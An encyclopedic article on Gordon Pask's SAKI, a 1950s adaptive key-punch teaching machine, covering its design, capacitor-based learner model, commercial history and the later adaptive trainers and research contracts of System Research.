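# Gordon Pask's SAKI and adaptive teaching machines for skill training

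## What was SAKI built to do, and where did it come from?

SAKI, the Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor, was a British teaching machine of the 1950s, designed by Gordon Pask, Elizabeth Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood. It trained people to work a key punch, a keyboard device that punches data into cards for a tabulating machine or computer to read. SAKI timed and checked a trainee's response to each character, then used those measurements to set the pace of the exercise and the amount of prompting. It was an early adaptive trainer, a machine that changes the exercise according to the trainee's performance. SAKI went on sale, and Stafford Beer, a management scientist who worked with Pask, thought it "possibly the first truly cybernetic device" to reach the market as a useful machine, as Bird and Di Paolo report in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*.

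### The key-punch operator's job

Punched cards go back to the US census of 1890, for which Herman Hollerith built the first automatic data-processing system. Clerks recorded each citizen's details as holes in a card the size of a dollar bill. The tabulating machine had a pin for every possible hole, and when a pin passed through a hole, a current flowed and advanced a counter. The census office processed the records of 62 million people in three years. Hollerith's company became IBM in 1924, after several mergers, and his name stayed on some of the key punches.

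The first versions of SAKI used a Hollerith keyboard with twelve keys, which the operator worked with one hand. Ten keys carried the digits 0 to 9, and the other two were an X key and a "top" key. Each column of the card held one character. A digit took one stroke, but a letter took two, which punched two holes in the same column: the top key and a digit for A to I, the X key and a digit for J to R, and 0 and another digit for S to Z. K, for example, was X and 2. Anyone who punched names therefore had to know the code for 26 letters as well as the position of twelve keys.

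A fast operator needs more than knowledge of the keyboard layout. In *Does interactivity require multimedia?* (1993), Horwood distinguishes keyboard knowledge (where the keys are and what they do) from touch-typing, a reflex in which the typist no longer thinks about single characters. He attributes an expert's speed mainly to a short, steady lag between one key and the next. Horwood was writing about ordinary typing, and his company distributed a later software version of SAKI, but Kay, Annett and Sime described much the same demands for the key punch in *Teaching Machines and their use in industry* (1963). The trainee had to know which key went with each character and enter sequences of characters at a high rate.

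Until the 1970s, punching cards was a common way to get data into a computer, and employers needed many skilled operators. Data had to be punched before the computer could process it, so slow punching delayed all the later work. Most of the operators were women, as Audrey Watters notes on the education-technology site Hack Education. In a booklet commissioned by a British government department, Kay and colleagues, psychologists at Sheffield, described a wider shortage of skilled workers and of instructors to train them. They reasoned that a job had to be important to justify its own teaching machine. They thought industry had many such jobs, and gave SAKI as an example of a machine built for one.

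### Teaching machines in the 1950s

Sidney Pressey had already introduced some teaching machines in the 1920s, after noticing that students learned quickly from devices that presented and scored tests. According to Kay and colleagues, nearly every machine available by 1963 followed one of three or four systems, including those of B. F. Skinner and Norman Crowder.

Skinner, a professor at Harvard, had spent years shaping animal behaviour with food rewards. He then applied the method to people, believing that being right was reward enough for them. His machines presented short passages, or frames, in a fixed order. Each frame asked for an answer in the student's own words and then revealed the correct one. The steps were so easy that students rarely made mistakes. According to Paul Saettler's history of instructional technology, quoted by Hack Education, an error rate above 5 to 10 percent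 was a reason to revise the programme. Skinner's programmes also withdrew help gradually, at points the programme's writer had chosen in advance. An engineering student might first answer questions from a fully labelled diagram, then from one with fewer labels, and finally from one with none.

Crowder's variation came shortly afterwards and was based more on practicality than on any theory of learning, according to EdTech Books' *Programmed Instruction*. His frames were longer and ended in a multiple-choice question. The right answer took the student to the next frame, while a wrong answer led to a frame that explained that mistake and sent the student back to the question. Students using the AutoTutor, one of the machines built for such programmes, read each frame on a projection screen and pressed a button to answer.

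Neither Skinner's design nor Crowder's used a running record of the individual student to decide what to show next. A linear machine, as Kay and colleagues call the Skinner type, could store answers, as the one from Aberdeen University's psychology department did, but the next frame was the same whatever the record contained. Crowder's system chose the next frame using only the answer just given, so a student who had made the same kind of mistake five times got the same explanation as one who had made it once. Speed didn't affect the choice of frame either. Students worked at their own pace, which suits someone learning trigonometry but is poor preparation for a job that depends on speed.

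### The lecture, the tutorial and the closed loop

The terms of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, make the gap easier to describe. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the field. In feedback, a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct the next one, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Kay and colleagues applied the idea to teaching by comparing a lecture with a tutorial. In a lecture, which they call an "open-ended" system, information travels one way. The lecturer doesn't find out what the audience understood until the end-of-term examinations, when it is too late to repair a failure or discover where it occurred. In a tutorial, which is a "closed-loop" system, the tutor asks a question, hears the answer and changes the explanation to suit. Tutorials are expensive because each one takes up a teacher's time for very few students,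 whereas one lecture or film can serve any number. The teaching machine was an attempt to respond to students' answers in this way without a tutor.

The booklet lists the parts that such a machine needs: a store of material to be taught, a display to present it, a way for the student to respond, and a way to check the response. These parts alone make a quiz. The booklet adds a store of the student's past performance and a controller that uses this store to choose what comes next. A store used this way is a learner model. Kay and colleagues considered the controller the most important part. They wrote that, strictly speaking, the teaching machine is the set of rules and the means of carrying them out, and the hardware is secondary.

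SAKI had all of these parts. Its learner model tracked how quickly and accurately the trainee responded to each character, so a slow correct answer counted differently from an immediate one.

### From Cambridge to Solartron

Pask started at Cambridge in 1949. He read Wiener's *Cybernetics* there and met McKinnon-Wood, a physicist, with whom he began to build machines. In 1953 they and Elizabeth Pask founded a company, System Research, which later sold versions of the machines the two men had begun as students.

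One of these was Musicolour, a light show that musicians controlled by playing into a microphone. Filters picked out features of the sound and drove the lights. Each filter's threshold shifted towards the average of its recent input, so repetitive playing gradually lost its effect and the performer had to try something else. The show toured theatres and ballrooms, ran into debt, and gave its last performance in 1957, after which Pask and McKinnon-Wood concentrated on teaching machines.

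The keyboard trainer was by then some years old. Horwood dates the first design to 1955, at System Research, while Bird and Di Paolo trace the work back to Pask's undergraduate years. The first firm date is 18 May 1956, when the British patent application for an "Apparatus for Assisting an Operator in Performing a Skill" was filed. The patent covers a wide range of teaching machines, and its title does not mention keyboards.

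The two patents differ on who invented SAKI. Bird and Di Paolo report that Gordon Pask, Elizabeth Pask and McKinnon-Wood all applied for the British patent, which was published in full in 1961. The American patent, *Apparatus for assisting an operator in performing a skill*, claims priority from the British application but lists only Gordon Pask as inventor. It was filed on 30 August 1957 and published on 16 May 1961, and its original owner was the Solartron Electronic Group. The shared credit seems more accurate, since Horwood also names all three as designers, citing Gordon Pask's 1982 retrospective article.

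Solartron had the machine made under contract. TIME's *Science* column reported on its exhibition at London's Physical Society and described it as an "electronic" teacher for routine skills such as typing and running radar equipment. McKinnon-Wood and Pask told the magazine that only extremely good human teachers can observe each pupil's habits in detail.

*Gordon Pask Publications* (2023), a bibliography, lists an article by Pask on a teaching machine for radar training in April 1957, fifteen months before the first one listed on keyboards. Most of the earlier patents that the American patent cites also concern radar, gunnery or flight, though the exceptions include a British aid to learning touch fingering on keyboard machines. SAKI thus had at least as much in common with military trainers as with the classroom machines of Skinner and Crowder.

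According to Horwood, one of the first commercial versions was a trainer for the twelve-key Hollerith keyboard, made for Solartron in 1957. It taught single key presses for numbers and double presses for letters and punctuation.

Sources expand the name SAKI in three ways, all referring to the same line of machines. Horwood, like Bird and Di Paolo, uses Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor. Kay and colleagues use Self-organizing Automatic Keyboard Instructor, and some accounts use Solartron Automatic Keyboard Instructor, after the company.

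### What Pask meant by difficulty

The patent application describes how an operator's attention fails, in a passage reproduced by Hack Education. If the data come too slowly, the operator gets bored and attends to something else. If they show too precisely what to do, the skill becomes too easy and the operator again gets bored. If they are too complicated or come too fast, the operator gets discouraged and loses interest in learning the skill. The aim is to stay between these conditions at every stage of learning, as a tutor with a single pupil tries to do.

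Skinner, by contrast, wanted learners to succeed on nearly every frame. Hack Education also quotes Bob Johnstone, who says that children hated programmed instruction and that its tiny steps bored the clever ones most. His remark supports the worry about boredom, but it concerns pupils working through verbal lessons, and a key-punch trainee on a fixed course of exercises might have reacted differently.

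A designer has to know what is difficult to keep a trainee between boredom and discouragement. In a July 1958 article called "Electronic Keyboard Teaching Machines", Pask argued that difficulty can only mean "something which this particular trainee finds difficult". He saw little point in building the designers' own idea of difficulty into a machine, and even less in using an average scale obtained by testing the same exercises on many people. Such a scale could be perfectly valid on average, he wrote, but would almost certainly never apply to a specified individual. A scale made for one person wouldn't last either, because what that person finds difficult at one moment may be easy the next.

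The objection to averages applies to programmed instruction. Kay and colleagues describe how the writer of a linear programme tests it on a sample of typical students, revises the sequences that fail, and then gives everyone the same frames in the same order. At best, each step is the right difficulty for the typical student. But two key-punch trainees with the same overall speed may be slow on different keys, and then no single exercise suits them both.

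How much this matters depends on how much trainees differ. If nearly every beginner stumbled over the same letter codes, a good fixed sequence with extra practice on those codes would serve most of them well. Pask's reasoning about what "difficult" can mean gives designers grounds for measuring each trainee, but it does not establish how much faster anyone would learn from a machine that did so.

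His point about change over time is harder to address. Bird and Di Paolo describe a learner as non-stationary, which means that the statistical properties of the learner's performance, such as average response time and error rate, change over time. Performance may hold steady for a while and then improve abruptly. Even the results of a thorough test on the first day of a course soon go out of date as the learner practises, so a machine that followed Pask's definition of difficulty had to keep measuring throughout the training.

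## How did SAKI follow a trainee and change the exercise?

SAKI took a new measurement every time the trainee pressed the right key. The trainee sat at a modified key punch wired to a display with two parts. The upper part showed four exercise lines of 24 letters and digits each. The lower part held cue lights, laid out like the keyboard, that showed which key to press.

The characters came on small sheets of film. In the early commercial machines that Horwood describes, each film went in front of a panel of lamps, and a matching "exercise block" screwed into the machine. The block held the same characters as the film, so the circuit could check each keystroke against the character that was lit. The course used about forty pairs of films and blocks.

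### One session, step by step

According to Bird and Di Paolo, a session began with a pass through all four lines. The pace was slow and the same for every character. The cue lights were bright and stayed on for a relatively long time, so a beginner could find each key by looking at them.

During this pass SAKI stored the trainee's response times on capacitors, components that hold electric charge. A capacitor started charging when the trainee pressed the correct key and stopped when the next character came up. A faster response left more time for charging. If the time allowance for a character is T seconds, the trainee responds after t seconds and the charging current I is steady, the stored charge is

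Q = I × (T − t).

With an allowance of 2 seconds, a response after 0.5 seconds stores three times as much charge as one after 1.5 seconds. The formula is a simplification, because a real capacitor charges more slowly as it fills, but it shows how a machine without digital memory could record speed. Patent classifiers put Pask's American patent among analogue computers, which calculate by varying electrical quantities.

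Once the trainee had completed all four lines correctly, SAKI had a first measurement for every item. It then repeated the line with the longest average response time, and from this point on it adjusted each item separately. The capacitors controlled valves (vacuum tubes), which set the time allowed for each item and the brightness and duration of its cue light. An item that the trainee had punched quickly came back with less time and a dimmer, briefer cue.

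Losing the cue made mistakes more likely at first. After a mistake, SAKI brought the cue back and lengthened the allowance. A shorter allowance reduced the largest charge the capacitor could store. A trainee who always responded in 0.5 seconds would get 1.5 seconds of charging under a 2-second allowance, but only 0.5 seconds under a 1-second allowance. The same response therefore counted for less as the item got harder, which probably kept the allowance from shrinking too far.

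As the trainee improved on an item, its lamp cue faded until only the character remained. Otherwise, a trainee could have followed the lamps indefinitely without learning the keyboard. In *Teaching machines for perceptual-motor skills*, Gaines warns of a similar danger in learning by example, where the trainee may be satisfied that the demonstrator is doing the task and not bother to learn it. Gaines worked at Cambridge's Psychological Laboratory and built a trainer for tracking tasks, in which the operator keeps a moving marker on target.

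In the end condition, no cues were left and every item in the line had the same time allowance, which meant that the trainee was equally proficient on every key. To stay there, the trainee had to keep both errors and response times within preset limits. Bird and Di Paolo, citing Pask's 1961 book *An Approach to Cybernetics*, report that trainees could reach this state, though their learning curves had plateaus on the way.

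### Beer at the machine

Stafford Beer described a session from the trainee's point of view in *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), in a passage that Bird and Di Paolo reproduce. The keys of the punch were blank because the aim was to type by touch. A "7" appeared in a small window, and a red light showed the position of its key. The trainee found the key and pressed it, and another number appeared.

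After a while he went straight to the 7, and the machine gradually dimmed its light. The 3 "always seems to elude you", he wrote, so the machine presented it more often and more slowly than the other digits. He had also been learning the 5, and its light was fading, but when he relapsed, the machine presented the 5 slowly and made its light bright again. Later the machine would replace single digits with short runs and then longer ones, so that the trainee could learn the rhythm of successive keys.

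Beer's example of the 5 shows that the machine could reverse its changes. A course that withdraws help on a schedule cannot restore it when a trainee forgets a key.

He also wrote that the trainee pays little intellectual attention and relaxes: "In short, you are being conditioned." This seems to conflict with the patent, which says that the operator should have as much freedom as possible to adopt a "preferred conceptual structure". The two statements are compatible if the freedom concerns how trainees organise the skill. SAKI let them remember the keys in their own way but gave them very little choice about what to do next.

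### Where the accounts differ

Beer describes a machine that showed one digit at a time from a random stream, in which difficult digits appeared more often. Romiszowski, in a 1986 book quoted by Horwood, likewise describes randomly selected letters that recurred in proportion to their difficulty. Kay and colleagues, in their 1963 booklet, instead describe a spot of light that moved along a fixed line of characters, which the trainee punched in order. The lines were graded in difficulty, and the machine repeated each one until the trainee reached a specified level, then went on to the next.

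Bird and Di Paolo's account falls between these. It has the four lines, but SAKI presents the items in them at random on the first pass and then returns to the line on which the trainee was slowest.

The accounts also disagree about timing. In the booklet, the light moved on as soon as the trainee pressed the right key or the time allowance ran out. If so, a capacitor that charged between the correct response and the next character would have had almost no time to charge. Either the booklet's description is simplified, or the machine it describes measured speed in another way.

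These were most likely different versions. Beer's had a window for single digits and was in use by 1959, while the booklet shows a four-line machine supplied by Cybernetic Developments, which bought the rights to SAKI in 1961. In all the accounts, the pace and the cues changed with the trainee's performance on each character, but the accounts differ on how a hard character got extra practice. With a random stream, the machine could show the 3 more often, whereas with fixed lines the trainee could get more practice on it only by repeating a whole line that contained it.

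### Why the prototype swung between too easy and too hard

Pask's prototype changed the difficulty of every item in a line by the same amount, based on the trainee's average performance on that line. The trainee's performance then oscillated, because the task kept alternating between too difficult and too easy. Bird and Di Paolo take this finding from the British patent.

A trainee's average can be good while one key is still very hard. The example below shows what happens in that case, using invented numbers and a simpler rule than SAKI's circuit.

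Suppose a trainee needs 0.4 seconds for the 7, 0.8 seconds for the 5 and 1.8 seconds for the 3, an average of 1.0 second. The allowance starts at 2.0 seconds. If the trainee responds in time, the allowance falls by half the time left over, and after a miss it rises by 0.5 seconds. The brightness of the cue light changes in proportion to the allowance.

The whole-line version uses the average response time to set one allowance for all three keys, and a miss on any key counts as a miss for the line. The per-item version applies the same rule to each key separately. In round 4 the trainee has a lapse and takes 1.2 seconds to press the 5 key.

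| Round | Whole line: allowance (s) | Whole line: result | Per item: 7 (s) | Per item: 5 (s) | Per item: 3 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | all in time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | misses the 3 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.0 | all in time | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.5 | misses the 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 (missed) | 1.83 |
| 5 | 2.0 | all in time | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.81 |

*Illustrative figures, rounded to two decimal places.*

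Under the whole-line rule, the good average in round 1 cuts the allowance to 1.5 seconds, which is too short for the 3. The trainee misses it, the allowance returns to 2.0 seconds, and the cycle starts again. The 7 is never difficult. Smaller corrections would reduce the swings, but any single allowance long enough for the 3 leaves the trainee at least 1.4 seconds to spare on the 7.

With separate allowances, the allowance for the 7 soon shortens, and by round 5 its cue is down to a quarter of full brightness. The allowance for the 3 hardly changes, and its cue stays at about nine-tenths of full brightness. The lapse on the 5 lengthens the allowance for that key and brightens its cue without affecting the other two keys. This trainee is still far from SAKI's end condition because the three allowances are so different. They can become similar only once the trainee gets faster on the 3, which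 the example does not include.

Adjusting each item separately removes the cause of oscillation in the prototype, where success on easy keys made the hard ones harder. A single key could still swing between too easy and too hard if the corrections were too large. The evidence that the method worked in practice is Pask's report that trainees reached a stable final state.

### Two changing systems, one stable relation

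Pask explained this more generally by describing both the trainee and SAKI as non-stationary. SAKI's pace and cues had no fixed values because they depended on the person at the keyboard. Neither the trainee nor the machine could be described well alone, but each responded to changes in the other, and together they could become stable. In Pask's words, the two were "coupled to produce an inherently measurable stationary system".

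SAKI measured a trainee's skill in much the same way that a pair of scales measures weight. To weigh a parcel, someone adds weights to the other pan until the beam is level, then counts them. SAKI adjusted time allowances and cue lights instead of weights. When these stopped changing, their settings measured what the trainee could do.

Gaines used the same idea for testing. Ordinary tests of tracking skill give everyone the same fixed task. People tend either to keep control and do well or to lose control and do badly, so it is hard to tell people within each group apart. Gaines's machine adjusted the difficulty until the operator was close to losing control. The difficulty then levelled off, and he could take a reading in less than ninety seconds. This supports Pask's claim that a person and a machine can reach a measurable balance. However, Gaines was testing an existing ability over a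 short time, while SAKI had to follow someone who was still learning.

However, a trainee on a plateau may be in a stable relation with the machine while still slow and dependent on the cues, so SAKI also needed a required speed and accuracy. Bird and Di Paolo note that Musicolour, Pask's earlier light show, had no such target, and that SAKI had one for commercial reasons. An employer who bought a keyboard trainer presumably wanted people who could type. But Beer later complained that engineers had taken the invention away. He suspected that they saw a machine for teaching people to type, when the cybernetic aim was to join the person and the machine into one self-regulating whole.

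After watching people use his machines, Pask concluded that they aim for "the non-numerical payoff of achieving some desired stable relationship with the machine" more than for any particular level of performance. The patent reports an "almost hypnotic relationship" even in quite simple jobs.

These observations don't show which motive trainees had, because someone who wants a high speed and someone who enjoys keeping in step with the machine will both try to keep up. Neither Beer nor Kay and colleagues mention a running score that a trainee could have pursued instead. A better test would give people a choice between a comfortable rhythm and a higher score.

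### What the "model" amounted to

Beer calls SAKI's record of the trainee a probabilistic model, as do Bird and Di Paolo. In the capacitor version, this record was a set of charges that showed how much time the trainee had left over on each item. Neither account describes a circuit that calculated probabilities from these charges. The word "probabilistic" better suits the machine Beer describes, in which a digit's record changed its chance of coming up next.

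A charge of this kind also combined speed with accuracy. A wrong answer left no charge and a very late correct one left almost none, so the two looked much the same. Kay and colleagues write that SAKI stored information about both accuracy and speed, so the version they describe may have recorded them separately.

SAKI did not record why a trainee made mistakes. On the twelve-key punch, someone who confused the top key with the X key could get every letter from A to R wrong. SAKI would treat this as eighteen separate weaknesses and slow down for each one. Practice with the cue lights might well correct the confusion, but a human instructor could have explained it in one sentence.

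Lake's *Adaptive Teaching Machines*, a 1963/64 symposium paper, describes a way to deal with such cases. Researchers first study the errors of many students to find the misunderstandings behind them. The machine keeps a register, such as a counter, for each misunderstanding, and adds to or subtracts from the relevant registers after every test question. If one mistake points to misunderstanding 1, 2 or 4 and another points to 2 or 5, number 2 is the most likely cause. SAKI's record of separate characters did not support this kind of inference.

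Trainees could also distort the record by slowing down on purpose, which would get them the same longer allowances as someone who was struggling. Gaines writes that Pask and his colleague Lewis later gave trainees a direct way to communicate with a training machine, because otherwise they could do so only by acting "in a stupid or peculiar way".

### Was SAKI adaptive?

Lake defines an adaptive machine as one with at least two registers that accumulate information about the student, and an overall controller that scans them and adjusts the training according to built-in rules. This excludes machines like the AutoTutor, which based each decision on the last answer alone.

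SAKI meets Lake's definition because it clearly had enough registers and also had an overall controller. If each capacitor had only set the cues and time allowance for its own item, SAKI would have been a row of separate controls, but it also compared all four lines to pick the slowest. In Beer's version, the changing frequency of the digits had a similar role, because showing the 3 more often meant showing the others less. Lake's distinction is real, although he worked for Cybernetic Developments and had a commercial interest in calling such machines adaptive.

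Gaines uses the word more narrowly. He regards training as a control problem, in which the trainer has to take someone from unsatisfactory to acceptable performance quickly and efficiently, and he distinguishes four ways to do it:

- **Fixed training** gives the trainee the final task immediately. For a key-punch operator, that would mean punching at full speed without cues from the first day.
- **Open-loop training** follows a graded sequence that is the same for everyone, as Skinner's programmes did.
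- **Feedback training** chooses the next task according to the trainee's current performance, using fixed rules.
- **Adaptive training** also revises those rules from one trainee to the next, so that they come to suit the population of trainees better.

By these definitions SAKI provided feedback training. It changed its settings all the time, but the rules for changing them stayed the same for every trainee. To be adaptive in Gaines's sense, it would have had to change those rules based on earlier trainees' results. For example, if trainees who lost their cues too early took longer to reach full speed, it would have had to fade the cues later for the next person. Gaines wrote that this process had so far been automated only on a digital computer, in work by Smallwood in 1962. Lake thought a machine could change its own rules if they were not working, but he treated this as optional.

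Part of SAKI's course was also open-loop. In the version that Kay and colleagues describe, the trainee's performance determined when to move to the next line, but the designers had already arranged the lines by difficulty. They did this despite Pask's objection to building in the designers' idea of difficulty.

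## Who bought SAKI, and who paid for the trainers that followed?

SAKI was expensive for a teaching machine. *Survey of auto-instructional devices* (1961), which Kopstein and Shillestad compiled for the US Air Force, lists its American price as $3,000 and its manufacturer as the Rheem-Califone Corporation. Audrey Watters reproduces the list on teachingmachin.es. Rheem-Califone also sold a Skinner-type machine, the Didak 501, for $157. The first model of Crowder's AutoTutor cost $3,000 to $5,000, but it could teach any subject for which someone had written a programme. SAKI taught a single job, so only an employer with many operators to train had much reason to buy it.

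Rheem-Califone also published a bulletin on automated teaching, which carried an article by Pask in December 1959. It is unclear whether the company built SAKI or sold machines that Solartron made. The survey calls Rheem-Califone the manufacturer but gives the machine's name as Solartron Automatic Keyboard Instructor.

### How many did they sell?

Solartron built its machines by hand and "is said to have sold over 200", according to Horwood. In 1961 Cybernetic Developments, a London company, bought the rights. Bird and Di Paolo, who rely on Pask's 1982 retrospective, report that fifty machines were then leased or sold.

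The figures of 200 and about fifty could both be right if they cover different periods. Solartron's first commercial machines date from 1957, so 200 sales by 1961 would mean about one a week, which a firm could manage even if it built them by hand. Cybernetic Developments would then have sold another fifty, bringing the total above 250. But Hack Education doesn't say which company sold the fifty or so machines, and a reader could take that number as the total for SAKI.

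Fifty is the safer number. It comes from one of the designers, who had no obvious reason to understate it. Horwood gives no source for the larger number. He was writing more than thirty years later as the distributor of a SAKI program, and the original machine's success was good publicity for it.

Neither number shows how many machines were used for training. Pask complained that it was hard to get buyers to train people with SAKI rather than keep it as a status symbol. An electronic teacher was a novelty around 1960, so a company could impress visitors with one even if its operators never used it.

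In 1959, during the Solartron years, Beer judged that SAKI was possibly the first truly cybernetic device to reach the market. He was Pask's friend and collaborator, and he was comparing SAKI with cybernetic "toys", so the standard was low. SAKI met it, since companies paid for the machine because they had a job for it to do. Bird and Di Paolo call SAKI a "limited financial success", which is compatible with Beer's judgement.

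Later patents belonging to IBM, Otis and Sylvania cite Pask's American patent. Applicants and examiners cite earlier patents to establish what was already known, so these citations do not prove that engineers at the companies learned anything from SAKI.

### SAKI as software

System Research returned to SAKI in the late 1970s and wrote the first version that ran entirely as software. The company sold it as a complete training station, based on a Research Machines 280Z microcomputer with the characters on the keys blanked off. By then SAKI used an ordinary QWERTY keyboard, and its customers were organisations that trained large numbers of typists. Horwood names three British customers: Honeywell Control Systems, Scheme Management and Scottish Gas. Each station cost over £2,500, and only "a handful" of major organisations bought it.

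A new design in 1981 adapted more flexibly to individual students and was easier for System Research to tailor to other applications and languages. Another version, in 1986, was written in C for MS-DOS, the operating system of most business PCs. It let customers add their own vocabulary to the exercises, adjust how responsive the program was, and keep detailed records of each trainee. This was still the current version when Horwood described it in 1993.

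The program judged trainees by accuracy and "smoothness", meaning a consistent lag between one key and the next. Once a trainee was accurate and smooth on a group of characters, the program replaced them with characters from the next level of difficulty. It presented characters more often if the trainee's performance on them fell below the limits.

Horwood distributed the program, so he was well placed to know its versions, prices and customers, but his explanation of why it did not sell better needs more caution. He thought buyers and reviewers preferred typing tutors with coloured screens and congratulatory messages, features he believed distracted from learning.

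He supports this with a story about a large, unnamed international organisation that evaluated SAKI and found it unsuitable. The evaluators forgot to erase the program's records, which showed that one had used it for less than five minutes and the other for less than two, and that neither had taken a test. If the story is accurate, the evaluation was worthless. Horwood also quotes Rushby, a writer on training, who found the program unexceptional at first sight but saw intense concentration after about 20 minutes. Software like this would be hard to sell in a brief demonstration. Still, one rejection is weak evidence of why other customers chose something else, and the earlier station's £2,500 price may have put off more of them than the plain screen did.

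### Trainers for other skills

System Research built many other trainers. Pask (1966) writes in *A Brief Account of Work on Adaptive Teaching and Measuring Systems* that the work began in 1954 and that most of the devices were for industrial training. By the mid-1960s the laboratory had largely turned to artificial skills, which a person could master in the few hours of an experiment. In a factory it was hard to isolate a skill, keep observing one trainee, or compare two situations that differed in only one respect.

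Eucrates was the most expensive of the early machines. Kopstein and Shillestad dated it to 1956, listed Solartron as its manufacturer and gave a price of $15,000 to $20,000. They classed it with SAKI as a teaching machine, but it may not have taught people. *Machine-to-Machine Conversation* describes it as a conversation between machines, in which a set of relationships passed from the teacher to the pupil. If the pupil was also a machine, Eucrates demonstrated teaching but could not have trained an employer's staff.

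For this reason, Eucrates was probably not the machine that Solartron showed at the Physical Society. The device in TIME's *Electronic Schoolteacher* had human pupils. SAKI or the radar trainer that Pask wrote about in April 1957 fits better, but the identification is uncertain because the same inventors and company were responsible for all three.

Among the later machines, a trainer for spotting trajectories came closest to a radar operator's task. *Research on Cybernetic Investigation of Learning and Perception* (Pask, Elstob and Mallen, 1966) describes an 8 × 8 grid of squares that could be lit from behind. A moving object appeared as squares lit one after another, and the trainee had to identify and intercept its path as early as possible. A teleprinter trainer, which Pask (1967) describes in a conference paper, was the most similar to SAKI. *Research into the Adaptively Controlled Instruction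 of Compensatory Tracking Skills* (Pask and Scott, 1969) describes the use of a tracking machine, on which the trainee kept a pointer centred on a dial. The table also lists two trainers from Pask's 1966 account, one for speed reading and one for recognising patterns of lamps.

| Trainer | Task | What it measured | What it varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleprinter | Press the right key for each character within a time limit | Five kinds of proficiency for each of 32 stimuli | Order of practice; delay before a cue appeared |
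| Trajectories | Identify and intercept a moving track | Proficiency on each trajectory; rate of learning | Intensity of a random light pattern; number of trajectories in use |
| Speed reading | Read text through a moving aperture, then answer questions | Scores on comprehension tests | Speed of the aperture; type of information to look for |
| Lamp patterns | Apply one of two rules to a group of lamps and press the matching buttons within 4 seconds | Rate of correct responses | Amount of help with each problem; time spent on each rule |
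| Tracking | Press buttons to keep a pointer centred | Accumulated error in each 50-second block | Average size of the disturbances |

The teleprinter trainer modelled the learner in far more detail than SAKI did. It needed 160 analogue memories, five for each of the 32 stimuli, whereas the capacitor version of SAKI stored a single charge per item. It also had as many kinds of cue as kinds of mistake. Each cue showed the trainee what sort of movement to make, by sight, sound or touch, and later cues gave less help. This was an advance on SAKI, though a larger record is useful only if different kinds of mistake need different practice.

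The tracking trainer was simpler. At the end of each block of sixteen possible disturbances, it compared the accumulated error with two thresholds. The disturbances grew by one step if the error was small, shrank by one step if it was large, and stayed the same in between. Their size could rise fifteen steps above the lowest setting. In the harder tasks, the buttons also reversed their effect according to a rule, and trainees had to remember which way each button currently worked.

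System Research also studied skills that involve more than one person. Pask described a machine for teaching small groups in 1962, and Lewis and Pask wrote about the development of communication skills "under adaptively controlled conditions" in a 1964 paper. This work was similar to what the US Army was funding at the time.

### What the sponsors paid for

The US Air Force supported System Research for most of the 1960s. One contract, AF 61(052)-402, funded research on adaptive teaching systems "with a capability for selecting and altering criteria for adaptation". This capability is close to adaptive training in Gaines's narrower sense, which SAKI did not provide.

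Horwood dates the reports on this contract to 1958, which is almost certainly wrong. *Gordon Pask Publications* dates them to 1961–1965 and lists the first technical note, on a model of learning, under 1962. Horwood also dates Pask's book *The Cybernetics of Human Learning and Performance* to 1965, ten years too early. The titles of the reports the Air Force received refer to research on design and a theory of learning, but not to a finished trainer for air bases.

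The Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored another contract, AF 61(052)-640, and a more detailed report covers the work from September 1962 to August 1965. In it, Pask and colleagues set out a mathematical model of someone learning a single subskill, such as spotting one trajectory.

The model describes the trainee's uncertainty about the task, H. Learning takes place only while H is between a minimum and a maximum, because people cannot cope with material outside those limits. If a block of practice starts with uncertainty H₀, then after time t

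H = H₀ × exp(−k(H₀ − H_min)t),

where k is a constant for that trainee. Suppose that k is 0.2, the minimum is 1 and the block lasts one unit of time. A trainee who starts at 3 reduces the uncertainty by 0.99, while one who starts at 2 reduces it by only 0.36. According to the model, then, a machine teaches fastest if it raises the difficulty after each block by just enough to bring the trainee's uncertainty back to the maximum.

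This model turns Pask's older idea of keeping trainees between boredom and discouragement into an equation. The equation assumes that people learn faster when they are more uncertain, so it does not test the idea. Pask and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty is hard to measure during learning and propose using difficulty and proficiency instead. They also note that the model fails once a trainee grasps a concept that unites several subskills.

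Much of the same report has little to do with training. It describes computer simulations of populations of simple and complex automata, which needed food and could die out, and its appendices are draft chapters for a book on the cybernetics of living things. The Air Force was paying for basic research, and System Research used the funding to study questions well beyond keyboard training.

The tracking experiments were closer to a military need. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored these too, and the trainees were told that they were controlling an idealised space vehicle. In October 1969 the sponsor received a comparison of adaptive and open-loop training on the same equipment, a kind of evidence that SAKI's sales history does not provide.

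The US Army wanted to know how groups make decisions and communicate under stress and overload when their members are free to organise themselves. It paid for this work through two contracts between 1963 and 1965, and again received reports. In the late 1970s the Army Research Institute funded further studies of learning and decision-making.

British public bodies mostly wanted research on everyday skills. In October 1970, Pask gave the Department of Employment a final report on teaching office skills that involved communicating, finding data and recognising it. The Road Research Laboratory received a report on strategies for learner drivers in June 1970 and a description of a driver training module in March 1971. The Social Science Research Council paid for studies of how individuals choose a way to learn.

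That last interest had grown partly out of trouble with the trainers. Pask found that, for some skills, about 30 percent of people made deliberate mistakes to change how the machine taught them. System Research responded with what he called an adaptive metasystem, which let students say how they wanted to practise. How closely the machine followed their preference depended on their success so far. Novices had no control, and partly proficient students had some. In the 1966 account, fully proficient students had complete control, but a year later Pask wrote that they should lose it again because they had nothing left to learn.

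Pask and Scott described CASTE in 1973 as a system for "exhibiting learning strategies and regulating uncertainty". In CASTE, the exchange between student and machine became a tutorial conversation. System Research had produced a five-volume manual for the system by December 1971, and its work for the Social Science Research Council now included teaching concepts of probability.

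## Does training that adapts to the learner work better?

The case for SAKI rests on a few figures from its designer. Bird and Di Paolo, citing Pask's 1982 retrospective, report that the machine could bring a novice to expert speed (7,000 to 10,000 key depressions an hour) in four to six weeks, with two 35-minute sessions every working day. They add that, by a conservative estimate, this took 30 to 50 percent less time than other methods.

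Two sessions a day for four to six weeks come to 23 to 35 hours of practice. A single daily session would halve that. Romiszowski, quoted by Horwood, writes that typical learners acquired "first-rate typing skills in only a few hours". He gives no speed there, so he may have had a lower standard in mind.

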